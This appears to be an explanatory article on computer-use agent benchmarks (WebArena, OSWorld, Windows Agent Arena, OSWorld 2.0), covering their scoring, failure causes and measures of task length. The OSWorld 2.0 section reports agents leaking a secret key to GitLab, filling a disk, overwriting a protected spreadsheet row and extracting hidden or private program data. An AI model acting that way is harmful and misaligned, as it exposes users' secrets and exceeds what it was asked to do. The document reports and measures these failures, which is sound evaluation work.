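Scores on WebArena-Verified were still well below 100% in 2026, so flawed scoring wasn't the only reason agents had done badly. In March, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported 67.3% for GPT-5.4 and 65.4% for GPT-5.2. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reported 60.1% for GPT-5.2 in its own set-up, with an average of 9.9 steps per task. GPT-5.4 scored 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web, over 25 points more than on WebArena-Verified. The two tests differ in tasks, websites and scoring, so the gap has no single explanation.

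In October, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reported a slightly higher score in *Web$hell*. Their harness converts each page into labelled files that the agent can search, and each button or form comes with the text that explains what it does. After every action, the harness reports what changed on the page. With GPT-5.6-Luna and a limit of 50 turns, the agent completed 67.9% of 789 tasks.

The same model scored between 26.4% and 57.8% in the three other harnesses in the comparison. The lowest score came from a harness designed for web research, which gives the model cleaned-up text. Cleaning a page can remove the information that an agent needs to use its buttons and input fields. But the comparison may overstate the new harness's advantage, because Kim and colleagues left out a simpler combination of web search and an ordinary browser. That combination scored 74.0% in a preliminary test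 on 100 of the tasks.

All of these runs used models weaker than the best available in late 2026, so an agent could probably score higher than 67.9% today. That figure can't be compared directly with WebTactix's 74.3%, because the tasks and scoring have changed. Agents' own mistakes also remain common. In the best set-up that Gan and colleagues audited on their 165 WebArena tasks, 102 runs with GPT-5.5 failed, often because the agent kept scrolling or answered too early.

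*WebArena-Pro* is a harder test with 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications, and it includes audio and video. The best agent in its first results, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 37.0% of the tasks within 50 steps.

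## OSWorld and Windows Agent Arena: tasks on a full desktop

A desktop task can leave its result in many places, such as a spreadsheet, a program's settings, or a folder that no open window shows. To make these results checkable, OSWorld and Windows Agent Arena, both from 2024, run each task in a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software. When the agent finishes, a program can check the machine's files and settings for changes. OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, uses the same approach for jobs that usually take a person more than an hour.

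### 369 tasks on a Linux desktop

Xie and colleagues run OSWorld's tasks on Ubuntu, a free version of the Linux operating system. They preferred it to Windows and macOS for copyright reasons, since researchers can freely share a Linux machine. The 369 tasks cover these programs:

| Programs | Tasks |
|---|---|
| LibreOffice (spreadsheets, documents and presentations) | 117 |
| Several programs together | 101 |
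| The Chrome browser, the VLC media player and the email program Thunderbird | 78 |
| The code editor VS Code and the image editor GIMP | 49 |
| The operating system itself | 24 |

Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours writing OSWorld's tasks and their checks. They took many ideas from places where people look for computer help, such as forums, how-to sites and video tutorials. Few of the questions people ask there involve several programs, so the students made up many of the tasks that do. OSWorld also includes 84 tasks from older datasets, such as Mind2Web.

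Many tasks start partway through someone's work, with a document or a few browser tabs already open, because people often need help at that point. Thirty tasks are impossible, for example because the user asks for a feature the program doesn't have. The correct answer to these is `FAIL`, so an agent that immediately gave that answer to every task would score 8.1%.

### One task from set-up to check

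Every task has a configuration file with the instruction, the set-up steps and the check. Windows Agent Arena uses the same format, and Bonatti, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *WINDOWS AGENTARENA*, print one of its files in full. The instruction is "Help me modify the folder used to store my recordings to the Desktop", and the recordings are ones made with VLC. An attempt runs as follows:

1. The software starts a clean virtual machine, opens VLC and clicks once in the middle of the screen.
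2. The agent receives the instruction and its first observation. It might open VLC's preferences, find the recordings folder, choose the Desktop and save.
3. The agent signals that it has finished, or it reaches the step budget.
4. The software fetches VLC's settings file from the virtual machine.
5. A checking function looks up the recordings folder in that file and compares it with the path of the Desktop. If they match, the agent scores 1. Otherwise it scores 0.

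An agent that picked the right folder but did not save would fail, because the settings file would still contain the old path. The function would pass an agent that edited the settings file directly without opening the preferences. Like WebArena's programs, it would not detect unrelated damage, such as a deleted video. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in OSWorld's checks.

OSWorld has 134 functions that check whether the agent completed its task. When the task is to remove Amazon's tracking data, a function checks the browser's cookies for any that belong to Amazon. For most office tasks, the function compares the agent's file with a reference file or checks a property such as the page style. Some answers, such as a researcher's citation count, change over time, so the function looks up the current value on the web when it scores the attempt.

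### The first results

Computer science students who hadn't used the software before completed 72.36% of the OSWorld tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds per task. On a sample of 100 WebArena tasks, they completed 88%, with a median time of 35 seconds.

In OSWorld's 2024 tests, the best model was GPT-4, which scored 12.24% when it read the accessibility tree. No model scored above 5.80% with screenshots alone. An agent that always gave up would score 8.1%, and only five of the 26 combinations of model and input format beat that. Results should therefore always be reported with the score for always giving up.

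Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed attempts and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. GPT-4V often wrote a sensible plan and then clicked in the wrong place. It sometimes repeated the same click until it ran out of steps, or opened an unwanted window and could not get back.

The models did better where they could type commands instead of clicking. GPT-4o scored 41.67% on the operating-system tasks in one set-up, while no model scored above 8.55% on the office tasks. One agent, asked to cut a section out of a video with GIMP, used a command-line tool instead. OSWorld scores therefore measure command-line skill as well as skill with a graphical interface, and this matters even more for later agents, which are much better at writing code.

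### Windows Agent Arena

Xie and colleagues also adapted 43 of their tasks to Windows. GPT-4V's results on Ubuntu and Windows had a correlation of 0.7, and they concluded that findings from Ubuntu would carry over to Windows. The correlation is weak evidence because GPT-4V scored only 4.88% on Ubuntu and 2.55% on Windows, equivalent to about two tasks and one task.

Bonatti and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built Windows Agent Arena, which has 154 tasks on Windows 11. They adapted about two thirds of the tasks from OSWorld, changing file paths, commands and checks where necessary. The rest are new and mostly involve programs that come with Windows, such as File Explorer, Settings, Clock and Paint. Typical examples are starting a three-hour timer and moving all the Word files in a folder to a new folder.

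Windows Agent Arena still uses LibreOffice for documents and spreadsheets, so it doesn't test Microsoft Office. Its tasks are also less varied than their number suggests. Ten of the 13 tasks for Microsoft's Edge browser are nearly the same as a Chrome task, such as turning on "Do Not Track" or making the text larger for the user's grandmother.

Windows Agent Arena's main innovation was to save time by running tasks in parallel. If a task takes 10 to 20 steps and each step takes 10 to 30 seconds, running a few hundred tasks one after another can take a day or more. Researchers can speed up the clock in a physics simulation, but not in an operating system where many processes run at once. Bonatti and colleagues instead spread the tasks over many machines in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In principle, every task can have its own machine.

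Windows Agent Arena advertises a full run in as little as 20 minutes. The actual median times ranged from 6.5 to 82 minutes, depending on the agent. The best-scoring agent took 45 minutes because the model that analysed its screenshots ran on CPUs instead of GPUs.

That agent was a version of Navi, which Bonatti and colleagues built for the benchmark. At each step, Navi gives a model the current and previous screenshots, the titles of the open windows, the contents of the clipboard and a list of earlier actions. The model can also write itself notes for later steps. Set-of-Mark boxes on the current screenshot show which items the agent can click.

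The quality of these boxes greatly affected Navi's score. With GPT-4V and boxes from OmniParser, a model that finds and describes icons, Navi scored 12.5%. When it also used Windows' accessibility tree to draw the boxes, it scored 19.5%, the best result in the paper. But on a complicated screen, reading the tree could take several minutes.

The human score of 74.5% comes from a single casual Windows user, who averaged 8.1 steps per task. This person completed 91.7% of the tasks in small utilities such as Clock and Paint, but only 42.8% of the VLC tasks. Someone who used VLC every day might have scored much higher. The comparison was still enough to show that Navi was far behind people in 2024.

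### What OSWorld-Verified repaired

By mid-2025, OSWorld's creators at XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, had collected about 300 reports of problems with the benchmark. Many came from companies that used it, including OpenAI and Anthropic. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes the repairs, which took a team of about ten people two months.

Some tasks use live websites, which had changed or begun to block automated visitors. One task relied on an export function that an internet speed-test site had since removed. The team updated the checks, replaced some websites with similar ones and sent some traffic through other internet addresses.

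Other tasks had unreliable set-ups. In one, the agent has to copy a screenshot to the position of the user's cursor in a document. The set-up program opened the document and pressed the down arrow eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line. If LibreOffice hadn't finished loading, the starting state was wrong. The program now waits until the file is open.

Many checks were also too narrow. For example, an instruction to double-space the first two paragraphs doesn't specify what should happen to the empty line between them, so the old check could reject a correct document because of that line. In VS Code, one task to change the background counted as impossible until an agent did it with an extension. Where possible, the team changed the checks rather than the instructions, to keep new scores close to old ones.

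XLANG Lab also copied Windows Agent Arena's use of the cloud. OSWorld can now run on up to 50 machines at once, which cuts a full run from more than ten hours to minutes. For the verified leaderboard, the maintainers run each developer's agent themselves. Before that, developers used their own versions of the benchmark, and some changed tasks to get higher scores.

OSWorld-Verified replaced the old tasks under the same name, so a score labelled "OSWorld" may come from either version. The number of tasks also varies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives it as 361, which excludes eight tasks that use Google Drive. Those eight require an account that each tester has to set up, and the maintainers allow developers to leave them out. Leaving them out makes little difference to the score, since an agent that scored 86% on 361 tasks and failed the other eight would score 84%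 on all 369.

### Scores on OSWorld-Verified

The leaderboard separates single models that use only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard from agents that have extra help, such as the ability to run code or the use of several models together. The table shows selected results from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which copied the official results up to August 7, 2026.

| Agent | Type | Step budget | Score | Date |
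|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | Agent framework that can run code | 100 | 90.2% | July 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Single model | 100 | 86.0% | August 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Single model | 100 | 83.4% | August 2026 |
| Holo3-35B-A3B | Single model | 100 | 80.4% | April 2026 |
| Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | Agent framework that can run code, ten attempts per task | 100 | 72.6% | December 2025 |
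| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Single model | 100 | 62.9% | October 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Single model | 15 | 42.9% | October 2025 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 20 points higher with a budget of 100 steps than with 15. Most of that gain came by 50 steps, where it scored 58.1%. The older Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower with 100 steps (41.4%) than with 50 (43.9%).

In December 2025, Agent S3 became the first agent on the list to beat the human score of 72.36%, but it made ten attempts at each task and kept one. A similar version scored 66.0% with a single attempt. By April 2026, single models were beating the human score with one attempt. The comparison slightly favors the models, because the students worked on the original tasks, before the repairs, in programs they didn't know. People who used these programs every day would probably have done better.

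Most of the top agents have a score from only one run. Holo3 had two runs, and the standard deviation of its scores was 2.2 points, almost as large as Claude Fable 5's lead over Claude Opus 5.

Epoch AI interprets a near-perfect OSWorld score as evidence that a model can carry out simple, realistic tasks on Linux. The tasks are simple in that most involve one program and take a person a few minutes at most.

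### OSWorld 2.0: jobs that take more than an hour

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) presents 108 much longer tasks. In one, the agent has to claim back a user's travel expenses. It must read the company's rules, find the receipts in the user's email, match them with bank charges and fill in a claim on an old-fashioned website, using personal details that appear only in a previous claim. While it is working, a new email changes what it should claim. Some of the evidence is inconsistent, so it should ask the user before submitting.

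For tasks like this, a language model plays the user and answers questions using only a limited set of facts. The email, banking, chat and other services are among 31 websites that the researchers host themselves, as WebArena's researchers do.

The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld, and 69.6% of the tasks take more than an hour. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls (single commands such as a click) per task. This number depends heavily on the agent. GPT-5.5 made 150 calls in 95 steps, while Claude Opus 4.7 made 597 calls in 161 steps when the harness let it make several calls per step.

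### Full completion and partial scores

OSWorld 2.0 divides each task into checkpoints, 27.25 on average, because a pass-or-fail score on tasks this long would treat an agent that got one detail wrong like an agent that did nothing. Some checkpoints count for more than others. The checkpoints describe the final state, so the agent can do the work in any order. Programs do most of the scoring, and a language model scores 11.53% of the total, covering things that are hard to check with a program, such as whether an email is appropriate.

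Let $N$ be the number of tasks, and let $c_{ik}$ be 1 if the agent satisfies checkpoint $k$ of task $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The weight of that checkpoint is $w_{ik}$. The two main measures are then

$$\text{partial score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\sum_k w_{ik}c_{ik}}{\sum_k w_{ik}}, \qquad \text{full completion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_k c_{ik}$$

If the agent files the expense claim with all the right receipts but one wrong account code, it gets most of the points for that task, though the task counts as a failure in the full-completion score.

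The table shows results from the June 2026 paper, with a limit of 500 steps. The first three models could make several tool calls per step, and the last two could make only one.

| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 |
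| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | $6.60 |

Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks here and earned a partial score of 54.8%. Epoch AI charts the completion rate, while Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score. Someone who wants to hand over a whole job needs the completion rate, but the partial score is better for comparing weak agents, which complete almost nothing. On the tasks it didn't complete, Claude Opus 4.8 still earned about 43% of the points on average.

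### Why agents failed the longer tasks

Unlike agents from 2024, these agents could usually click accurately and write working code. Losing track of the task was a more common cause of failure.

In a task about purchase orders, chat messages change the rules while the agent is working. The first message overrides an earlier rule, and a later one changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. Agents often kept following the old rules. GPT-5.5 also edited the spreadsheet's underlying code directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one of the approvals.

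The two models typically differed in this way. GPT-5.5 did 78% of its work through code, files or programming interfaces, which was fast but risky when the result had to preserve a program's own structure. Claude Opus 4.7 split its work more evenly between code and the visible interface, and its failures more often came from long attempts that never quite produced the right result.

Other failures had different causes:

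- **Not asking.** In a student visa application, some of the financial evidence is missing. Weaker agents submitted the form without it when they should have asked the user.
- **Acting too late.** On a hotel booking site, a pop-up keeps moving. The agent sees the close button in a screenshot, but by the time it clicks, the button is somewhere else.
- **Lacking specialist knowledge.** Agents had to rebuild a metal bracket from an engineering drawing. Their models looked plausible but had the wrong dimensions.
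- **Not checking.** In the expense task, an agent read the rules, compared the bank charges and submitted the claim, but left mistakes in it.

Every model in the analysis devoted less than 7% of its work to recovering from its own mistakes and repairing them.

Full completion fell sharply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models compared by task length completed any that take more than 163 minutes. But short tasks weren't always easy. Among tasks that take a person less than half an hour, the models' average partial score was below 30% on 44.4% of them and above 70% on only 11.1%. For example, an agent that sees only occasional screenshots can't close the moving pop-up, which a person closes without thinking.

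Some agents also caused harm while working. One uploaded a software project to GitLab along with a secret access key that it should have removed. Another had about 398 MB of disk space left, downloaded 372 MB of audio and filled the disk. OSWorld 2.0 reports these side effects separately, so they don't lower the completion score.

The researchers also criticise agents for avoiding the visible interface. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did this in about 33% of tasks, and in about 14% they extracted hidden data from a program. Some of this behaviour is arguably acceptable. Editing a settings file directly can be a good way to do what the user asked, and the original OSWorld gives it full marks. Reading private data that the user never meant to share is more serious.

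### Scores since June 2026

Scores rose quickly after the launch, but the newer ones are hard to compare because an August release changed some of the tasks and their scoring, and developers have used different versions. The table combines results from Steel.dev and from the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard of Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the benchmark.

| Model | Source of the result | Full completion | Partial score |
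|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, higher result | 44.33% | 77.67% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and scoring | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Snorkel AI | 39.25% | 69.56% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, lower result | 31.43% | 68.31% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.34% | 62.72% |

Snorkel AI lists two results for Claude Opus 5 at the same reasoning setting, 13 points apart in full completion, and doesn't explain the difference. It also lists two results at each of the four lower settings, and the same set is higher every time. A change of release between the two sets of runs could explain this, but there may be another reason. Either way, the best agents now complete roughly a third to almost half of the tasks, up from a fifth in June.

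Companies often publish only the partial score. OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Steel.dev, these are partial scores on a subset of the tasks that runs offline, so they shouldn't be ranked with the results above.

The step budget also affects the gap between models. On Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard*, GPT-5.5 has a partial score of 46.7% with 150 steps and 49.5% with either 300 or 500. Claude Opus 4.7, making one tool call per step, scores 20.3%, 39.8% and 49.1% at the same three budgets. GPT-5.5's lead shrinks from 26.4 percentage points with 150 steps to 0.4 with 500.

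In early December 2026, Snorkel AI's leaderboard had no OSWorld 2.0 results for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, two of the strongest models then available, so the best score an available model could achieve may well have been higher than 44.33%.

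## What counts as the length of a task

A task can be long by one measure and short by another. Filling in twenty cells of a spreadsheet takes at least twenty actions, all on the same screen. Finding an old order may take only five clicks, but each one opens a different page. Researchers often use the word "steps" for more than one of these five measures:

- **Reference actions** are the actions in a recorded or annotated trajectory that completes the task.
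- **Agent steps** are the cycles of observation and action that an agent actually goes through, including its mistakes.
- **Navigation length** is the number of moves to a different page, directory or screen that the task requires.
- **New observations** are observations with content that the agent hasn't read earlier in the episode.
- **Human time** is how long a person takes to do the task.

The shampoo search described earlier had five page changes and five new observations, but they don't match up one to one. Going back to the list of orders was a page change that showed the agent nothing new, while seeing the home page was a new observation that required no page change.

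Human time doesn't follow directly from the number of actions either. In *UI-CUBE*, Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues (2025) timed people on imitations of common business software. Tasks in the SAP stock system and the Concur expense system both took about 34 steps, but the SAP tasks averaged 183 seconds and the Concur tasks averaged 130.

### Counting new observations

New observations have no standard definition. One way to define them is to treat each observation as a set of pieces of content, such as the lines of an accessibility tree. Suppose an episode has the observations $o_1, \dots, o_T$. Let $C(o_t)$ be the set of pieces in observation $o_t$, and let $W_t$ be the pieces that the agent itself wrote before step $t$, such as text it typed into a form. The unread content at step $t$ is then

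$$U_t = C(o_t) \setminus \Big( W_t \cup \bigcup_{s<t} C(o_s) \Big)$$

and the number of new observations is

$$N_k = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|U_t| \ge k\,\big]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the observation has at least $k$ unread pieces, and 0 otherwise. A single new line is enough when $k=1$, while $k=100$ counts only large changes, such as a whole new page.

The table applies the definition with $k=1$ to some difficult cases.

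| What happens | Actions | Page changes | New observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A menu with ten unfamiliar entries opens | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent opens a page five screens long and scrolls to the end | 5 | 1 | 5 if it sees one screen at a time, 1 if it receives the whole page at once |
| The same pop-up appears twice, and the agent closes it each time | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent goes back to a page it has already read | 1 | 1 | 0 |
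| The agent types numbers into twenty cells of a sheet it has already read | 20 or more | 0 | 0 |

The menu would no longer count if $k$ were 11 or more. A low threshold also picks up trivial changes, so every new minute on a desktop clock would produce a new observation. But a high threshold can miss an attacker's instruction, which may fit on one line. A study of attacks therefore needs a low threshold and a way to ignore trivial changes.

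The definition leaves out the agent's own text because otherwise each number the agent typed into the spreadsheet would make the sheet count as new again. But a total that the sheet calculated from those numbers would be new.

Scrolling is harder to deal with, because the count depends on the harness. In the tests by Xue and colleagues, SeeAct and Agent-E captured the full page in one long screenshot, while Browser Use, Claude Computer Use and Operator saw only the visible part. The same page could therefore count once for SeeAct and five times for Operator. A second measure avoids this problem by adding up the unread content:

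$$V = \sum_{t=1}^{T} |U_t|$$

Each piece of content counts once, when the agent first sees it, so $V$ is the same whether the agent reads a page in one observation or in five. This makes $V$ better than $N_k$ for comparing agents with different observation formats, while $N_k$ shows how often an agent had to take in something new.

### A flight search with nine actions

Mind2Web includes a task to compare fare types for one adult flying from Springfield, Illinois, to Austin, Texas, on April 29, 2023. Deng and colleagues print the first four recorded actions. The other five actions in the table are invented.

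| | Action | What appears | New page? | Unread content? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Type "Springfield" as the departure city | A list of matching airports | No | Yes |
| 2 | Click the airport in Springfield, Illinois | Its name in the field | No | No |
| 3 | Type "Austin" as the destination | A list of matching airports | No | Yes |
| 4 | Click the airport in Austin, Texas | Its name in the field | No | No |
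| 5 | Click "One way" | The same form without a return date | No | No |
| 6 | Open the calendar | The dates for April and May | No | Yes |
| 7 | Click April 29 | The date in the field | No | No |
| 8 | Click "Search" | A page of flights | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | Click "Compare fares" | A page of fare types | Yes | Yes |

The task takes nine actions but has only two page changes. With $k=1$, it has six new observations: the home page, two lists of airports, the calendar, the flights and the fares. With $k=100$, only the three full pages (home, flights and fares) would count, assuming each has at least 100 lines and the lists and calendar have fewer.

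The nine actions matter for judging how well an agent fills in forms, while the two page changes better indicate how far it has to navigate the website.

### The shortest human routes through OSWorld

In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026) worked out a minimal human trajectory for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks. Most tasks came with a source, such as a forum answer, whose instructions the researchers translated into OSWorld's actions. Where the source was missing or unclear, they identified the steps themselves and compared them with the benchmark's reference solution. Two computer science graduate students went through the tasks twice and checked each other's work. The team then performed the actions by hand in the virtual machine to confirm that OSWorld's checks accepted the result.

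These trajectories are minimal for an ordinary user. They include keyboard shortcuts, but outside the operating-system tasks they include a script only if the source suggested one. An agent that edits a whole spreadsheet with a short program can therefore take fewer steps than the minimal trajectory.

Abhyankar and colleagues counted each trajectory in two ways. The first counts every action as a step. The second groups consecutive actions if a person could perform them all correctly from the same screenshot. For example, clicking a cell, typing a formula and filling the column can form one group. In the flight search, typing "Springfield" and choosing the airport would belong to different groups, because the list appears only after the typing.

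| Application | Single actions per task | Groups per task |
|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 13.2 | 4.5 |
| LibreOffice Impress (presentations) | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Thunderbird | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| Chrome | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| VLC | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Operating system | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| VS Code | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GIMP | 2.8 | 2.0 |

Spreadsheet tasks need more than twice as many actions as Chrome tasks, but almost the same number of groups of actions. Many of the extra spreadsheet actions happen on a screen the user can already see. In Chrome, actions more often open a new page or window, so the user has to look again.

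The number of groups is the closest published figure to a count of new observations, but the two can differ because a new group may begin on a screen the agent has seen before, for instance when a dialog box closes. The group count also leaves out any final screen that the agent only has to read. The published averages don't separate out the 101 tasks that use several programs, which probably require the most movement between screens.

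### How many extra steps agents take

Abhyankar and colleagues compared the trajectories of 16 agents with the human ones and concluded that even the best agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. These figures aren't simple ratios of steps. They come from a weighted efficiency score (WES), which also penalises long failures:

$$\text{WES} = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\frac{h_i}{a_i}\right)\left(1-\frac{\bar{a}_{\text{fail}}}{S}\right)$$

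Here $n$ is the number of tasks, and $r_i$ is 1 if the agent completed task $i$ and 0 if it didn't. The human trajectory for task $i$ has $h_i$ steps, and the agent took $a_i$ steps. The average length of a failed attempt is $\bar{a}_{\text{fail}}$, and $S$ is the step budget.

The highest-scoring agent, Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5, completed 41.4% of the tasks. Its WES was 15.6% when the researchers compared it with single human actions and 9.6% when they compared it with groups of actions. Dividing 41.4 by these scores gives 2.7 and 4.3, so both figures describe the same agent and include the penalty for failures.

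If the agent's failed attempts used half the step budget on average, the second factor would be 0.5 and the first would have to be 31.2%. A typical successful attempt would then have taken only about 1.3 times as many steps as the human trajectory. The extra steps on successful tasks were therefore probably well below 2.7 times the human number, at least when each action counts as a step.

The same division with single actions gives 2.2 to 5.2 for the six agents that completed more than a fifth of the tasks. The other ten completed so few that their results are weak evidence about efficiency. All 16 agents are now old, so the figures don't show how efficient the agents of late 2026 are.

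Other studies compare agents' steps with people's more directly. For each Online-Mind2Web task an agent completed successfully, Xue and colleagues divided the agent's number of steps by a human annotator's, then averaged these ratios. Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as the annotator, while the other agents took about the same number. Operator explored websites more thoroughly and completed the most tasks, so its extra steps weren't necessarily wasted. Cristescu and colleagues found that agents took 1.5 to 3.3 times as many steps as people on simple tasks, and 1.2 to 2.1 times as many on complex ones.

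Xue and colleagues found that failed episodes had nearly twice as many steps as successful ones for Browser Use, Claude Computer Use 3.7 and Operator. They attribute this mainly to repeated actions and unexpected pop-ups. But the failed tasks were also harder on average, so they would probably have needed more steps even if the agents had succeeded. Step limits reduced the gap by cutting off the longest failures, at 25 steps for Browser Use and 50 for Claude Computer Use 3.7.

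An agent can take many steps and see almost nothing new. In one failed OSWorld attempt, the agent GTA1 had to make Bing the default search engine in Chrome. Its planning model produced the correct instruction, to click the list of search engines, but a second model, which works out where to click, kept selecting points near the browser's tabs. The agent repeated this mistake for 18 steps, which took 27 minutes and cost $8.47. It reached its 100-step limit after wasting 72 steps in loops of this kind.

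The number of steps an agent takes on the same task also depends on what it can see. Abhyankar and colleagues gave Agent S2 an image-editing task with three kinds of input. It took 49 steps with screenshots alone, 17 with an accessibility tree as well, and 12 with numbered boxes added. On a document-editing task, however, adding the tree raised the number from 21 to 50. The researchers tested only one task per application, so the results don't show which input is best.

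Step counts also don't show how long the agent takes. Agent S2 took 50 steps and just over 40 minutes to create a restricted user account on Linux. GTA1 took 54 steps but almost twice as long, because it produces several plans at each step and has a model choose between them.

### The four benchmarks compared

The table gives published task lengths for the four benchmarks and for the live version of Mind2Web. A blank cell means none of the works discussed so far gives a figure.

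| Benchmark | Actions by a person | Agent steps | Page or screen changes | New observations | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | 7.3 recorded actions, mean | Not applicable, because agents only predict actions | | | |
| Online-Mind2Web | 1–5 steps in 83 tasks, 6–10 in 143, 11 or more in 74 | 2.6 times the human number for Operator's successes | | | |
| WebArena | | 9.9 steps, mean for GPT-5.2 on WebArena-Verified | | | 110 seconds, mean |
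| OSWorld | 2.8–13.2 actions, means by application | About 30 steps, mean | | 2.0–4.5 groups, means by application (closest measure) | 112 seconds, median |
| Windows Agent Arena | 8.1 steps, mean for one user | | | | |

The human times for WebArena and OSWorld are almost the same, but WebArena's is a mean, which a few very slow tasks can raise a lot, and OSWorld's is a median. Xie and colleagues measured a median of 35 seconds on WebArena tasks, less than a third of the OSWorld median.

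Researchers often describe the tasks in these benchmarks as short. *OSWORLD 2.0*, whose own tasks have a median human time of about 1.6 hours, calls the original OSWorld tasks "short and narrow". The original tasks involve an average of 1.35 applications each. The number of page and screen changes in a task is a separate measure of length, and the column for it is empty for all of the benchmarks.

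OSWorld has the best evidence that navigation is short. In each of its nine applications, the average task needs between 2.0 and 4.5 groups of actions, so a person rarely has to handle more than a few screen changes. This evidence doesn't cover tasks that use several applications, which make up more than a quarter of the benchmark.

The average **Mind2Web** recording has 7.3 actions, so it has at most 7.3 page changes if each action loads at most one page. Tasks that involve filling in forms have far fewer. The statement is therefore true on average, though Deng and colleagues note that tasks often span several pages and give one example with 14 actions. In another example, they mark the actions that load a new page, but they don't publish a total for the dataset. Readers could count page changes fairly well from the OSU NLP Group's dataset, which includes the page's HTML before every action.

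**WebArena** is more mixed. GPT-5.2 averaged 9.9 steps per task on the repaired version, so it can't have opened many pages on a typical attempt. But an agent that gives up early also takes few steps, so the average doesn't show how many pages the tasks required. Some tasks need a lot of navigation. Copying every code project that belongs to Facebook, for example, could mean opening each one in turn.

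Windows Agent Arena tasks probably involve short navigation too, since about two thirds of them come from OSWorld and the one human tester averaged 8.1 steps per task. The tester failed about a quarter of the tasks, so the average may not reflect how many steps the hardest ones need.

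## Does length itself cause failure?

Agents usually succeed less often on longer tasks. On Online-Mind2Web in 2025, success fell steeply from easy tasks to medium ones, which were labeled only by how many steps a person needed. Perhaps each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. But longer tasks also differ from shorter ones in other ways, and an agent may reach its step limit before it can finish.

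### A fixed chance of error at every step

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, whatever happened before, and one wrong step ruins the task. The chance of completing a task of $n$ steps is then

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from this model and rearrange it to find the length $H_s$ at which the success rate falls to a chosen level $s$:

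$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Chance of getting a step right | Success on 7 steps | Success on 30 steps | Success on 100 steps | Length at which half of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 4% | 0.003% | 6.6 steps |
| 99% | 93% | 74% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 693 steps |

If every step has the same, independent chance of success, raising that chance from 99% to 99.9% adds only about six points on a benchmark of 7-step tasks, but it lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long at the success rate it previously had on the 7-step tasks.

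The model fits Mind2Web badly. The best system in the 2023 paper got 52.0% of steps right on new tasks, and the recordings average 7.3 actions. The prediction is therefore $0.52^{7.3} \approx 0.8\%$, or about two of the 252 tasks, but the system completed 5.2%, or 13 tasks. On unfamiliar websites, the prediction is 0.1% and the system completed 5.1%.

Much of this gap could come from using averages. The table shows four invented sets of tasks. In all of them, tasks average 8 steps and the agent gets 52% of steps right.

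| Set of tasks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Every task has 8 steps, and every step has a 52% chance | 0.5% |
| Half the tasks have 4 steps and half have 12 | 3.7% |
| The chance per step is 73% on half the tasks and 31% on the other half | 4.0% |
| Every task has four steps with a 73% chance and four with a 31% chance | 0.3% |

When tasks vary in length or difficulty, nearly all the successes come from the short or easy ones. Steps that are not independent produce the same pattern as varying difficulty, since a system that can handle a website's layout will probably get most of the steps on that site right. Differences in difficulty between the steps of a single task have the opposite effect on the task success rate, because one hard step is enough to fail the task. Mind2Web probably contains all of these effects, so its two averages can't show how errors build up.

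### Agents on live websites can recover

Deng and colleagues fail a task after one wrong step, but an agent on a live website can often click the back button and try again. If it notices and repairs a share $r$ of its mistakes, the chance of getting past each step rises to

$$p' = p + (1-p)\,r$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $r = 0.8$, this is 0.98. The success rate on a 20-step task then rises from 12% to 67%, even though the agent is as likely as before to get each step wrong on its first try. But repairs take extra steps, so with a tight step budget the agent can fail because of mistakes it would otherwise have repaired.

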